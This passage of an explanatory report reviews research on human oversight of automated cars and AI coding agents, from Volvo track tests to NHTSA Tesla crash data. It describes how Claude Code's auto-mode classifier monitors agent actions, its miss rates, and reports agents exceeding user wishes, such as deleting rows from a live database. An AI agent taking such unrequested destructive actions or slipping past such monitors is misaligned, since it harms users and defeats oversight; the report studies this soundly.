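The two groups noticed the obstacle at about the same time. The median surprise reaction came 7.6 seconds before the obstacle in the high-trust group and 7.3 seconds before it in the low-trust group. Among drivers whose hands were off the wheel, those with low trust took hold of it 2.4 seconds before the obstacle and those with high trust 1.2 seconds before. The low-trust group began steering 1.9 seconds before the obstacle and the high-trust group 1.1 seconds before. If the high-trust drivers had poorer eyesight or were less alert, their surprise reactions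 should have come later too. Their delay came between noticing the obstacle and acting, which fits the idea that they were waiting for the car to respond.

Expectation doesn't fully explain the crashes, because 25 of the 46 high-trust drivers avoided the obstacle. These 25 tended to look surprised earlier than the high-trust drivers who crashed, though the difference was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Pipkorn and colleagues suggest that some of these drivers were still tracking the car ahead closely while others were following the situation only in general terms.

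As Pipkorn and colleagues acknowledge, the trust ratings also have a weakness because drivers gave them after the event. A driver who has just hit a rubbish bag has a reason to report having trusted the car, since that explains the failure to act. The same problem affects a 2018 analysis by Gustavsson and colleagues, in which 95% of the drivers who crashed said they had expected the car to act.

Behaviour recorded before the obstacle appeared does not have this problem. *Out-of-the-loop crash prediction* (Tivesten, Victor and colleagues, 2019) examined the full half-hour for 54 of the drivers. Drivers were more likely to crash if they spent little time looking at the road ahead, kept their gaze unusually fixed on the centre of the road, or responded slowly to attention reminders. An algorithm that combined all three patterns was very good at identifying the drivers who crashed. It still needs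 to be tested on new drivers, because an algorithm tuned to a few dozen people may fit their quirks. The fixed gaze matters to designers of attention monitors because staring straight ahead can look like good supervision.

Requiring drivers to hold the wheel made no clear difference. Half of the 60 trained drivers had to keep their hands on it, and nine of those 30 crashed, compared with seven of the other 30. The requirement didn't lead to earlier steering either. Pipkorn and colleagues add that holding the wheel might still help in other emergencies, such as when the system suddenly turns the wheel the wrong way and the driver could resist by reflex.

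### The same obstacle with a takeover request

In their 2022 experiment, Pipkorn and colleagues used the same manoeuvre with the balloon car on the same track, but 33 drivers did not have to supervise the car and could read or use a phone. Of these, 17 received a takeover request 9 seconds before the obstacle and 16 received one 18 seconds before. Another 15 drivers used adaptive cruise control, steered for themselves and received no request. All 48 avoided the balloon car.

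The fairest comparison is with the 30 drivers in the 2018 experiments who had to avoid the balloon car rather than the bag.

| What the car did | Takeover request | Drivers | Hit the balloon car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steered and controlled speed under the driver's supervision | None | 30 | 8 |
| Controlled speed only | None | 15 | 0 |
| Drove without supervision | 9 seconds before the obstacle | 17 | 0 |
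| Drove without supervision | 18 seconds before the obstacle | 16 | 0 |

The samples are small, so the true crash rate could still be as high as 9% where none of 33 drivers crashed, and 18% where none of 15 did. The supervised drives also came from an earlier experiment, so the groups may have differed in other ways. Even so, eight crashes in one arrangement and none in the other three is a large difference.

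The request gave drivers time to prepare and removed any doubt about who was driving. Drivers who received the later request still had six seconds before the lead car moved aside. Once they had switched off the automation, a recorded voice told them to drive the car, and they could no longer wait for the system to act. The drivers with cruise control received no request, but they were already steering. All 15 said they had noticed the obstacle before the lead car moved. Their success suggests that people can intervene unprompted when the manoeuvre is clearly their responsibility.

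An earlier request also led to gentler driving. Drivers with 18 seconds' notice tended to slow down before the obstacle appeared. The cruise-control group's sideways acceleration was about 1.4 times as high as theirs. Drivers with 9 seconds' notice swerved slightly harder than the cruise-control group.

These successes depend on the car issuing a request in time. The researchers knew where the balloon was and could time the request accordingly, so the experiment doesn't show how these drivers would have coped if the car had failed without issuing one.

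Other tests with takeover requests had similar results. In an earlier track experiment described in *The automation effect* (Pipkorn, 2020), every driver took over and avoided the hazard, after both short and long periods of automation. They responded much like drivers who had been in control throughout. A later thesis, *The driver response process in assisted and automated driving* (Pipkorn, 2022), adds results from public roads and reports that drivers looked at the road ahead less than in manual driving for up to 15 seconds after a takeover request. A driver can therefore switch off the automation within five seconds and still be looking away from the road.

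These results are better than those from many simulator studies, in which drivers responded late or drove worse after automation. Pipkorn suggests several reasons. People in a simulator face no physical danger, and the simulated motion and visual cues may be poor. Many simulator studies also issued the request just as the hazard appeared, so drivers had to find the wheel and pedals while the gap was closing. A driver in manual control starts with hands on the wheel, which makes automation look worse by comparison. This criticism applies mainly to takeover requests, because the 21 crashes without a request happened in a real car on a track.

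### A request to watch the road

A car can also ask its driver to watch the road without asking for a takeover. Gold, Damböck and colleagues tested this in a BMW simulator with 32 company employees, who worked on a visual task while the car drove at 120 kilometres an hour. The car asked the driver to monitor the road six seconds before each of six situations in which it was uncertain. In two of them, a hazard began to move two seconds after the request, leaving four seconds to respond. Either a pedestrian walked out from behind a broken-down car, or a compressor rolled into the lane from roadworks.

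Drivers who watched with their hands off the wheel did not intervene in 10 of 33 cases, compared with 2 of 20 for those who also held the wheel. This difference may be due to chance. Gold and colleagues grouped drivers by what they did, regardless of their instructions, so those who chose to hold the wheel may also have been warier to begin with. Drivers who intervened did so an average of 2.1 seconds after the hazard moved, compared with 1.7 seconds for a separate group driving without automation.

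The request to watch put these drivers in the overseer's position at short notice. They knew that the car was uncertain, but not whether it would cope, and some expected it to. For ethical reasons, the simulation had the pedestrian stop one metre into the lane, so a driver who did nothing passed very close without a collision. Drivers who did not intervene left the decision to the car, but they did not see the harm that could result.

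### What training and experience change

Russell, Atwood and McLaughlin (2021), in *Driver Expectations for System Control Errors, Driver Engagement, and Crash Avoidance*, tried to change drivers' expectations directly. They gave 96 people in Virginia a car whose steering assistance was either more or less capable. The training described the assistance accurately to some drivers and made it sound better or worse to others. After driving on public roads, each person was surprised once on a test track, either by the car drifting out of its lane or by a vehicle ahead moving away to reveal a slow one.

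Drivers whose training had raised their expectations took their hands off the wheel more on public roads, regardless of what the car could do. But neither the training nor the car's capability changed how quickly drivers responded to the surprise. This fits the Volvo results, where training that described the failure in advance did not prevent it. Briefings seem to shape habits more readily than decisions made in a second or two.

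After the surprise, drivers in every group kept their hands on the wheel and their eyes on the road more. Their reported trust stayed high and did not change significantly. Drivers can therefore supervise more closely without reporting less trust, which is another reason for caution about the ratings in the Volvo experiments.

Several drivers did not brake for the slow vehicle and left the adaptive cruise control to slow the car. An overseer who correctly expects the system to brake will not brake either, and a researcher could wrongly score that as a failure to respond. To tell the two apart, an experimenter has to know what the system would have done and what the driver believed it would do.

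In simulator experiments on silent failures, the size and speed of the hazard matter again. The project report Safe-D (2021) combined a simulator experiment on such failures with records of crashes and near-crashes in ordinary driving. Models based on looming predicted drivers' responses better than models based on a reaction time. This agrees with the findings of Louw and colleagues and with the evidence-accumulation models described earlier. An average reaction time from one experiment is therefore a poor guide to how quickly drivers will respond to a failure that unfolds at a different speed.

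Drivers using automation may also do less before a hazard becomes urgent. In *Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving*, a simulator study, most drivers in manual control acted early. When they supervised a car that steered itself, their first manoeuvre came later and with less time left before a collision. In a doctoral thesis on anticipating other vehicles' moves, He (2020) found that reliance on the automation might matter more than whether drivers looked at the cues. Both results are consistent with the Volvo videos, in which drivers saw the obstacle and waited.

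### How often drivers step in needlessly

All 76 drivers in the Volvo experiments needed to act, so a driver who took the wheel at any hint of danger would have had a perfect score. The experiments measured how often drivers missed a failure, but not how often they would have intervened when the car was about to handle the situation itself.

An earlier experiment in the Volvo series comes closest to measuring needless interventions. Thirty drivers met the balloon car, but this time their car braked by itself two seconds before it would have hit and stopped just short. Only one driver steered before the braking began. Another five steered afterwards, and ten others told the interviewers that they had felt an impulse to brake or steer but didn't act on it. This suggests that people rarely preempt, but the drivers' restraint may not carry over to the other 76, because these thirty had been told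 that the car could drive itself for the whole trip and that they should keep their hands off the wheel.

The braking time from the earlier experiment is still a useful comparison. Among the 60 trained drivers, whose car never braked, the median driver who had to hold the wheel began steering 1.3 seconds before reaching the obstacle, and the median driver who didn't have to began at 1.6 seconds. The car in the earlier experiment would already have been braking by then, so many of the drivers who avoided the obstacle had waited past the point where that car would have shown that it was handling the obstacle. Even the median low-trust driver, who began steering at 1.9 seconds, was slightly past that point. Few of these drivers' interventions would have been needless with that car, whether they waited on purpose or were still reacting.

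Other experiments included events that could have supplied a count. Louw and colleagues had four harmless events for every two critical ones, as did Gold and colleagues, but neither paper analyses the harmless events. In the BMW simulator, about a fifth of the drivers without automation changed lanes or otherwise responded before the hazard moved. Gold and colleagues called this reasonable and left those drivers out of the timing results, which makes sense for measuring reaction times but excludes the people who preempted.

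*Hazard perception in manual and hands-off Level 2 driving* included versions of its hazards that never became dangerous. In one event, the dangerous and harmless versions looked the same to drivers until a pedestrian reached the edge of the road. This design can show how often people brake when no danger follows. A full test of the overseer's decision would also need a mix of real hazards that the system handles and ones it misses, and some penalty for stepping in.

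The missing figure can decide whether supervision is worthwhile. Suppose, as before, that a system fails on 5 of 100 hazards and a needless intervention counts as a loss of 1. A driver who misses 28% of failures would average 1.4 crashes. If a crash counts as a loss of 100, the loss from crashes alone is 140. That exceeds the loss of 95 from preempting every time, so the number of needless interventions hardly matters.

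If the harm is weighted at only 10, the crashes add up to 14, compared with a total of 50 if the system is left alone. An overseer who stepped in needlessly 3% of the time, matching the one driver in 30 who steered early, would bring the total to about 17 and so be well worth having. At a rate of 50%, the total would be about 62, which is worse than having no overseer.

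## Experiments with people overseeing software agents

Experiments with software agents can test whether people recognise danger when they have as long as they like to decide, because approval prompts have no time limit. A driver who brakes too late for a stopped car, by contrast, may have run out of time. In the software experiments so far, most people have not recognised the danger.

### One dangerous command among many prompts

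Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, hired through a research vendor for a coding study. They worked in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, one approval prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one. Approving it did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.

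Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused. Anthropic also ran the commands through the classifier, the AI model that stands in for the user in auto mode, and it blocked 937 of them (89%). The classifier blocked 800 commands that testers had approved, while testers refused six that the classifier allowed. Both allowed the other 110. Requiring approval from the tester as well as the classifier would have raised the share of commands stopped only from 89.0% to 89.6%.

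About 17% of testers who saw the dangerous command early in a session refused it, compared with about 5% of those who saw it after 50 or more other prompts. The classifier did equally well throughout. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have clicked faster from the start. But even early in a session, about five in six testers approved the command, so fatigue explains only a small part of the failure.

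The testers would have lost nothing if the command had run, whereas the programmer with the full disk would lose a month of measurements and has more reason to read carefully. Anthropic was also testing its own product, which it was about to make the default. And the comparison omits how often testers refused harmless commands, which is half of what Sheridan and Parasuraman's criterion requires.

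An approval prompt also tests whether a person can recognise a dangerous action that the agent has already shown them, not whether they can notice and interrupt one in time.

Records from real work show the same pattern as the experiment, but they are weaker evidence. Anthropic examined sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged, and had an AI model grade the harm in each. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for, such as deleting rows from a live database, appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. The people using each mode may have been doing different work, and the figures don't cover sessions that were never flagged.

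Even so, Anthropic advises people to review the agent's actions themselves when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the systems customers use. This advice makes sense if the reviewer reads each command carefully, but the experiment suggests that many people would not.

### How the classifier decides

Most actions never reach the classifier. Claude Code first applies any rules the user has set, then lets the agent read files and edit files in its working folder. Most other actions, including shell commands that delete things, go to the classifier before they run.

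According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It does not see the agent's explanations, which might persuade it to make a bad decision, or the results of tool calls, which might contain instructions planted by an attacker. With the full disk, it would see the request to make room and the command to delete the folder, but not the list of what the folder contains. It would have to judge whether the request covers deleting that folder. Under its instructions, anything the agent chose by itself counts as unauthorised until the user says otherwise.

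The classifier works in two passes. The first gives a quick yes or no and leans towards blocking. Only the actions it flags go to a second pass, in which the model reasons before deciding. On 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic employees, the first pass alone would have blocked 8.5% of harmless actions, and the two together blocked 0.4%. But adding the second pass also raised the miss rate from 6.6% to 17% on 52 real actions in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted.

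Those 52 actions were probably harder to judge than the commands in the tester experiment, because each was a plausible attempt to help. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as permission.

Suppose ten of every 10,000 tool calls are dangerous. With these error rates, the classifier would block about eight of the ten, along with about 40 harmless calls. Most of the blocks would be unnecessary, but each would cause little disruption, because the agent receives the reason and usually finds another way to do the task.

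If the classifier blocks three actions in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code pauses auto mode and goes back to asking the user for approval. According to Anthropic's manual, auto mode resumes once the user approves the action. The user can also open a list of recently blocked actions and approve one for a retry. If the agent is running where nobody can answer a prompt, the blocked action does not run. These safeguards all depend on the classifier blocking something, so when it allows a dangerous action, it fails without alerting the user.

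A user who foresees a hazard can also preempt it with an instruction such as "wait until I review before deploying", which makes the classifier block matching actions until the user lifts it. The classifier rereads the conversation each time to find the instruction, so the block may be lost if Claude Code drops the instruction when it condenses a long session. Anthropic recommends a written rule for anyone who needs a guarantee.

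### Why people reject plans more often than actions

Claude Code can also present a plan for the whole task before changing any files. Users reject 39% of these plans but only 3% of requests to approve a single action. Anthropic takes this difference as evidence that people review plans more carefully.

That is probably part of the explanation. The user sees a plan once, and it describes the task in ordinary language, so they can compare it with what they wanted. A single command may be one of dozens that day, and judging it can require knowing what the earlier ones did. A plan is also easier to reject because there is no half-finished work to undo.

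But the two percentages do not measure the same thing. Users who reject a plan are invited to say what should change, so many rejections may be requests for a different approach. Most single commands are routine and deserve approval. The rates would differ even if people read plans and commands equally carefully.

A plan can also leave out an important detail. The programmer might approve a plan to "clear out old results" without learning which folder the agent would clear.

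### Checking at intervals

A person can also let the agent work for several steps and then look at the result. In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2026) began by watching and interviewing eight people as they used existing agents for five tasks, including booking travel and editing images. Seven of the eight disliked checking only at the end. One of the agents let users take control at any time, but six participants said this still left them unsure when to look.

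Participants usually checked whether the final screen looked right and, if it did not, went through the steps from the beginning to find the problem. They then told the agent how to correct the first wrong step, and the agent redid the work from there. In three runs of a cooking game, participants could see that something was wrong but overlooked the original mistake because they expected the agent to correct itself later. Some of the Volvo drivers had similarly waited for the car to act.

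Zhou and colleagues turned this pattern into a formula for spacing the checks. Suppose the user has confirmed everything up to step i and will next check after step j. If every step takes the same time, the expected time from there to the end of the task is

T(i, j) = C + P(no mistake) × V(j) + Σ P(first mistake at m) × [(m − i)D + F + (j − m + 1)R + V(m − 1)]

C is the time the user needs to confirm that the work looks right. If it does, V(j) is the shortest expected time for the rest of the task. The sum covers every step m at which the first mistake could have happened. If it happened at step m, the user spends D inspecting each step up to m, then F explaining the correction, and the agent spends R redoing each step from m to j. V(m − 1) is the shortest expected time to finish the task from the last correct step. A program works backwards from the end of the task and chooses the next check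 that makes T smallest.

The formula accounts only for time, and it assumes that the user always recognises a mistake at a check and that one mistake makes everything after it wrong.

To test the schedule, Zhou and colleagues had 48 people supervise a simulated agent that shopped, edited images and played the cooking game. Each person did every kind of task twice, once with checks at the scheduled times and once with a single check at the end. The intermediate checks cut the average time from 264.70 to 228.86 seconds, or 13.54%, and 39 participants (81%) preferred them. The checks saved about 29% of the time when the mistake came early and 2% when it came in the middle, but made the task take 4.5% longer when it came late.

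The saving would probably be smaller in ordinary use. Six of each participant's seven trials contained a mistake, but at the model's error rates about a third of runs would contain none, and extra checks in those runs only take up time. Participants also did not try checking every step. In simulations of other schedules, Zhou and colleagues found that randomly placed checks did nearly as well if there were the right number of them.

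### Fewer mistakes, fewer checks

The simulated agents got 7% to 12.5% of steps wrong, in line with older agents that completed only about 30% of tasks in multi-step tests. The best spacing changes as agents improve.

In their simulations of image editing, Zhou and colleagues used times of 10 seconds to confirm the work, 3 to inspect a step and 10 to redo one. The time to explain a correction does not affect how often the user should check, because every mistake needs a correction. In a long task with these times, if the agent gets 9% of steps wrong and the user checks every four steps, finding and redoing mistakes adds an average of 10.5 seconds to the 10 spent confirming. Each check moves the confirmed work forward by 3.2 steps on average, so supervision adds 6.4 seconds per step. Checking every three or every five steps would add 6.6.

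| Steps the agent gets wrong | Best number of steps between checks | Time added per step | Time added per step if the user checks every step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9% | 4 | 6.4 seconds | 12.3 seconds |
| 1% | 12 | 1.8 seconds | 10.2 seconds |
| 0.1% | 39 | 0.5 seconds | 10.0 seconds |

The best spacing grows more slowly than the agent improves. Waiting twice as long between checks roughly doubles the chance of a mistake in the interval, and also doubles the average amount of work to inspect and redo. When mistakes are rare, the best spacing is therefore close to

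√(2C / (q(D + R)))

where q is the share of steps the agent gets wrong. An agent that makes a hundredth as many mistakes needs a tenth as many checks.

A short task may need only one check. In a 16-step simulation by Zhou and colleagues, the model put a check after nearly every step when the agent got 70% or fewer of the steps right, and a single check at the end when the agent got 99% right. When only some steps were error-prone, the model placed more checks around those.

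This arithmetic applies only to work the agent can redo, so it doesn't cover deleting the only copy of the measurements. For deletions, the check has to come before the action. Zhou and colleagues suggest that designers consider compulsory checks for high-stakes actions regardless of how accurate the agent is.

### Mistakes that survive a check

Real users do not recognise every mistake they look at. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people six short programming tasks each and an agent to write the code. In two of the tasks, the code contained a mistake that the automatic tests did not catch. The participants had been told that passing the tests did not guarantee that the code was correct, yet they fixed only 28 of these 71 silent failures. For 34 of the 43 they did not fix, they rated their confidence in the code at four or five out of five.

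In 65 of the 71 cases, participants checked the work beyond running the compulsory tests. Often, though, they reran the supplied example or asked the agent to check its own code, neither of which was likely to expose the mistake. In one task, the agent's billing code ignored refunds. A participant could have exposed this by entering a charge and an equal refund, which should have left a balance of zero. In 35 cases, participants produced evidence that revealed the mistake, but in five of those they did not realize what it meant.

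A visible failure made people more careful, but perhaps not for long. Participants fixed 12 of the 24 silent failures that came straight after a visible failure, but only one of the 11 that came after a visible failure and then one correct task. Those 11 cases came from only six people, so the true drop could be much smaller. The result resembles the Volvo experiments, in which an earlier fault did not seem to prepare drivers for the obstacle.

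Giving people more ways to intervene does not solve this problem either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) studied a web agent whose users could edit its plan, watch it work, take over the browser and approve irreversible actions. Twelve employees of a large technology company used it for three tasks at once. Among attempts that did not run out of time or hit technical faults, the person and agent together got one of nine pizza orders wrong, five of ten recipe collections, and ten of twelve comparisons of aquarium ticket costs. One participant believed a log that listed three items in the shopping cart, although the browser showed two.

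Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues later tested a display that set out the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Twelve people found mistakes faster with it, but their judgments were not meaningfully more accurate. When they missed a mistake, they were more confident that the agent was right.

### Watching live and predicting when people step in

Many users do not want to watch an agent continuously. Eight of the twelve people in the first study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues wanted to do something else while the agent worked. The 17 developers interviewed for *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) mostly gave agents small tasks and could review the results afterwards, so they did not have to watch in real time.

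One response is to have the agent predict when its user would step in, and ask only then. In *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026) recorded 20 people as they each did 20 web tasks with an agent they could pause or override at any point. People stepped in to correct mistakes, add preferences they had not mentioned, and deal with parts of a page the agent could not handle. Some also preempted the agent, stopping it to avoid a possible mistake, especially if the mistake could not be undone or the task had gone wrong before.

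The overseers differed widely in how they worked with the agents. Some rarely intervened, and some stepped in late and finished the task themselves. Others took over often and shared the work throughout, and still others made short corrections early and then handed control back.

Guo and colleagues trained AI models on these records to predict, before each step, whether the user would intervene. The best model was right on 85.3% of steps, but so was a rule that never predicted an intervention, because people let most steps pass. A fairer measure combines the share of interventions the model predicted with the share of its predicted interventions that happened. The model scored 0.30 out of 1 on this measure, and a rule that predicted an intervention at every step scored 0.26.

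Despite these modest scores, an agent that asked for help only at the predicted moments got ratings 36.8% higher on average than the earlier version. Sixteen people rated the new agent, but only four of them had used the earlier one. The ratings also do not show whether the new agent prevented more mistakes.

Even a perfect prediction of when people intervene may not show when they should. An agent trained on the 1,053 testers' decisions would learn to expect approval for most dangerous commands. Such predictions may be more useful for learning what a user wants than for deciding when the user needs to prevent harm.

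These experiments also do little to test the timing of live interventions. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people oversaw OpenAI's web agent Operator by watching recordings of it. They let a recording play to approve of what the agent did and skipped ahead to disagree. Skipping ahead can reveal an objection, but it cannot stop the agent, which has already acted.

### The same job under three arrangements

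Suppose an agent takes 10 seconds over each of 120 steps and gets 1% of them wrong. Watching it live takes the person 20 minutes, as does approving each step in advance at 10 seconds per prompt. Checking every 12 steps adds about three and a half minutes, including time to redo mistakes.

These figures assume that the overseer catches everything. In the experiments, people refused 13.6% of dangerous commands at approval prompts and fixed 39% of silent failures in finished code. The tasks were too different for these rates to show which arrangement works better, and there is no comparable figure for people watching an agent as it works.

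The arrangements also protect against different kinds of harm. An approval prompt can prevent a fast deletion if someone recognises the danger. Periodic checks come too late for that, but they stop a small mistake from spoiling hours of later work. Someone watching live can catch a mistake that develops slowly, or stop the agent when it announces something worrying.

For the full disk, the programmer could combine them by having the agent ask before every deletion and by checking the rest of its work at intervals. With only a few prompts to answer, the programmer would have more time to open each folder before approving its deletion.

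## Records from cars and coding agents in use

Crash files, vehicle recordings and agent logs show how overseers respond to real hazards rather than staged ones, and they cover far more people than the experiments do. But most of these records start from an event, such as a crash or an interruption, so they capture only some of the times an overseer had to decide whether to intervene.

### Seconds of warning before a crash

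NHTSA, the American road-safety regulator, investigated Tesla's Autopilot, a Level 2 system that combines adaptive cruise control with automatic steering. NHTSA's closing summary, *ODI Resume* (2024), covers 956 crashes in which Autopilot was initially alleged to be in use. Investigators set aside 489 for reasons such as too little data or another vehicle being at fault. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something that an attentive driver had time to respond to. In another 145, the car left the road where grip was poor, and in 111 it left the road after the driver accidentally switched off the automatic steering.

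NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) includes 109 of these crashes, all frontal, for which investigators had enough data to work out how long before impact an attentive driver could have seen the hazard.

| Time the hazard was visible before impact | Crashes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 10 seconds or more | 19 | 17% |
| 5 to 10 seconds | 40 | 37% |
| 2 to 5 seconds | 42 | 39% |
| Less than 2 seconds | 8 | 7% |

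The hazard was visible for at least five seconds in 59 of the 109 crashes. In the worked example, a motorway driver travelling at 30 metres a second on a dry road had to start acting 2.4 seconds before impact. A five-second view would give that driver about 2.6 seconds to decide what to do, so a shortage of time is unlikely to explain most of these 59 crashes.

NHTSA also examined what drivers did in 135 incidents. In 82% of them, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all, and in 78% the driver steered that late or not at all. One second of hard braking slows a car from 108 kilometres an hour to about 79, which makes a crash less severe but seldom prevents it.

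NHTSA concluded that these drivers were not paying enough attention to driving. The drivers had passed the checks Tesla then used to monitor their attention, so NHTSA also blamed the checks. In December 2023, Tesla recalled about two million cars to strengthen the warnings, and NHTSA later opened another inquiry into whether the remedy worked.

The timings also fit another explanation. A driver reading a phone and a driver watching a stopped lorry and expecting the car to brake would both fail to brake in time. On the Volvo test track, nearly all drivers were looking at the road just before the obstacle, and more than a quarter still hit it. To distinguish inattention from waiting, an investigator would need to know where each driver was looking and what the driver expected the car to do, but the published timings cover only the hazard, the brakes and the steering wheel.

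In the 19 cases where the hazard was visible for ten seconds or more, the driver may have been watching it and trusting the car to brake, rather than not paying attention. Even with plenty of time to become suspicious, a driver who believes that the car brakes late has no reason for suspicion during most of those seconds. The difference affects the remedy, because a warning that makes drivers look up does little for one who is already looking and trusts the car.

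Crash files also leave out the drivers who waited successfully. The files would contain one crash whether 1,000 drivers waited for their cars to brake and 999 cars did, or ten drivers waited and nine cars did. Estimating p, the chance that the system will fail to handle a hazard, therefore requires a count of hazards as well as crashes.

Even the count of crashes is incomplete. According to NHTSA, Tesla's cars mostly send data about a crash only when it sets off an airbag or a similar device, and only 18% of crashes reported to the police set off an airbag. The records may therefore miss drivers who waited too long but had only a minor crash.

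### Switching off the steering by accident

In 55 of the crashes that NHTSA examined in detail, the driver appeared to have switched off the automatic steering without meaning to or without noticing. Turning the wheel hard enough switched off the automatic steering but left the cruise control on, so the car kept its speed while nobody steered. In 43 of these cases, the car crashed less than five seconds after the driver overrode the steering.

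Autopilot's design made this mistake easier. It resisted drivers who tried to adjust the steering, and pushing hard enough to overcome the resistance switched the automatic steering off. A driver who meant to nudge the car away from a lorry could end up responsible for all the steering. Other manufacturers' systems that NHTSA tested let the driver steer for a moment and then resumed on their own.

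Such crashes show that intervening carries its own risk, as in the earlier calculation with an overseer who botches one intervention in 20. They can't be used to estimate that error rate, because nobody counted the overrides that ended harmlessly. NHTSA attributed the crashes mainly to disengaged drivers in combination with the design, and as far as it could tell, they were not failed attempts to preempt a hazard.

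NTSB's *Passenger Vehicle Collision with Residence* (2026), a preliminary report from the American accident investigator, describes a more recent override, in Katy, Texas, on 19 June 2026. A Tesla driver had engaged Full Self-Driving (Supervised), another Level 2 system, and then overrode it by pressing the accelerator all the way down. The car was going more than 70 miles an hour in a 30 mph zone when it left the road and hit a house, killing a person inside. The crash shows that a driver's override can take effect even when it makes the situation far more dangerous. NTSB has not yet determined the cause, so the crash is not evidence about a decision to preempt.

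### Takeovers on ordinary roads

Most interventions end without a crash and so never reach a regulator. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected recordings of 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers using driver assistance on real roads. Each recording combines video of the road with data on speed, braking and steering, from ten seconds before the assistance switched off to ten seconds after. Wang and Zhou removed unclear cases and takeovers in which the driver wanted to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, leaving 6,206 in which the driver continued in the same lane.

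Time to collision indicates how urgent each takeover was. It is the gap to the vehicle ahead divided by the speed at which the gap is closing. Among takeovers with a measurable approach to a vehicle ahead, the lowest value in the five seconds before the assistance switched off was typically 12.8 seconds, more than five times the 2.4 seconds that the motorway driver needs. Most drivers apparently stepped in long before the last effective moment, although the calculation treats both vehicles' speeds as constant, and the one ahead may have been about to brake.

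The danger often increased after the driver took over. In 2,031 takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance switched off. In 78.5% of these, the time to collision then fell below its lowest value from the previous five seconds. When drivers braked, the average time to collision reached its lowest point about 1.2 seconds after the assistance switched off. The car typically took about 2.1 seconds to stop closing or return to its earlier time to collision, and about a quarter of cases took longer than five seconds.

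Drivers tend to step in when a gap is closing, and brakes take time to work no matter who applies them, so the takeovers didn't necessarily make matters worse. Any estimate of the last effective moment to intervene has to allow for that delay.

A smaller group of recordings more closely resembles the overseer's problem. Wang and Zhou reviewed 749 takeovers with signs of danger, such as very hard braking or a small safety margin. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead, and in 97 of those, the vehicle was clearly visible in the video but missing, late or inconsistent in the recorded data. Some of these may have been silent failures that the driver corrected. The recordings can't confirm this because they don't include which vehicle the manufacturers' own systems had selected to follow.

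Wang and Zhou also compared takeovers with stretches of the same drives in which a gap was closing and the driver left the assistance on. They fitted a model to the way drivers braked after takeovers, then used it to estimate how a human would have driven the previous second. The difference between the actual looming and the looming in this human version is the excess looming. (Looming here is the closing speed divided by the gap.)

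Suppose a car is 40 metres behind another and closing at 4 metres a second. If the assistance does nothing for a second, the gap shrinks to 36 metres and the looming is 0.111 per second. If a human driver had cut the closing speed to 3 metres a second over that time, the gap would be about 36.5 metres and the looming 0.082. The excess of 0.029 is larger than in at least nine out of ten of the moments Wang and Zhou analysed. They estimate that it would raise the odds of a takeover in the next quarter of a second by about 70%, for the same current looming.

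This pattern resembles the expectation model of Bianchi Piccinini and colleagues, in which drivers respond to looming they did not predict. But Wang and Zhou's model compares the car with an average human driver, whereas a driver who knows the system well would compare it with the system's usual braking. Excess looming also added little to the prediction. Given one moment just before a takeover and one that was not, a model without excess looming ranked the two correctly 75.6% of the time, and a model with it did so 76.5% of the time.

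Unlike crash files, the stretches without a takeover include drivers who left the system alone without harm. They are an imperfect comparison, because some of those drivers may have seen no hazard. Wang and Zhou also note that the recordings do not establish what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on.

### Why drivers step in

A recording shows that a driver pressed the brake, but usually not why. For *An Analysis of Driver-Initiated Takeovers during Assisted Driving*, Schwager, Grimm and colleagues (2024) asked Porsche employees to say their reason aloud after every intervention on their commute. The car controlled its own speed, followed other vehicles and slowed for bends, while the driver steered. The 17 drivers whose data the team analysed intervened 3,335 times in 93 hours, or once every 1.7 minutes.

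Few of these interventions were responses to a suspected failure. With each driver weighted equally, 53.7% were matters of taste, such as going slightly faster on a straight road. Another 27.7% were responses to traffic situations the system was not built for, mostly giving way to other vehicles or stopping at red lights. The drivers knew the system well, so in those situations they were almost sure it would not respond and had no reason to wait.

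Errors in sensing other vehicles accounted for 7.0% of the interventions. In just under half of these, the system had failed to detect a vehicle, or about one such intervention per hour of driving. It would be badly wrong to treat all 3,335 interventions as signs of distrust or as corrections of dangerous mistakes.

Another 77 interventions, or about one in 43, were accidental. The crash files on accidental overrides have no comparable figure, and the Porsche rate can't be applied to them because the Porsche system did not steer.

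In the same study, all 17 drivers agreed that they would be more satisfied if they had to intervene less, and those who intervened more often tended to be less satisfied. The correlation is only suggestive with so few drivers, and unsatisfied drivers may also intervene more readily.

*Why do drivers and automation disengage the automation?* (Nordhoff and De Winter, 2023) draws on interviews with 103 Tesla users. The drivers said they took over when they anticipated a failure, saw unwanted behaviour such as erratic steering, or thought the road or weather unsuitable. By their own account, then, drivers do preempt the automation, but they can't report how often the car would have handled the situation without them.

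### Interrupting a coding agent

Logs from coding agents are more complete than those from cars because they contain the user's requests as well as the agent's actions. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analyses use of Claude Code in late 2025 and early 2026. People who had used it for about ten sessions interrupted it in 5% of turns, compared with around 9% for more experienced users. Experienced users also approved everything automatically more often, in over 40% of sessions among those with 750 sessions, compared with roughly 20% among those with fewer than 50.

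Anthropic interprets this as a change in how people supervise. Beginners check each action at an approval prompt, so they rarely need to interrupt, while experienced users let the agent work and step in when something goes wrong.

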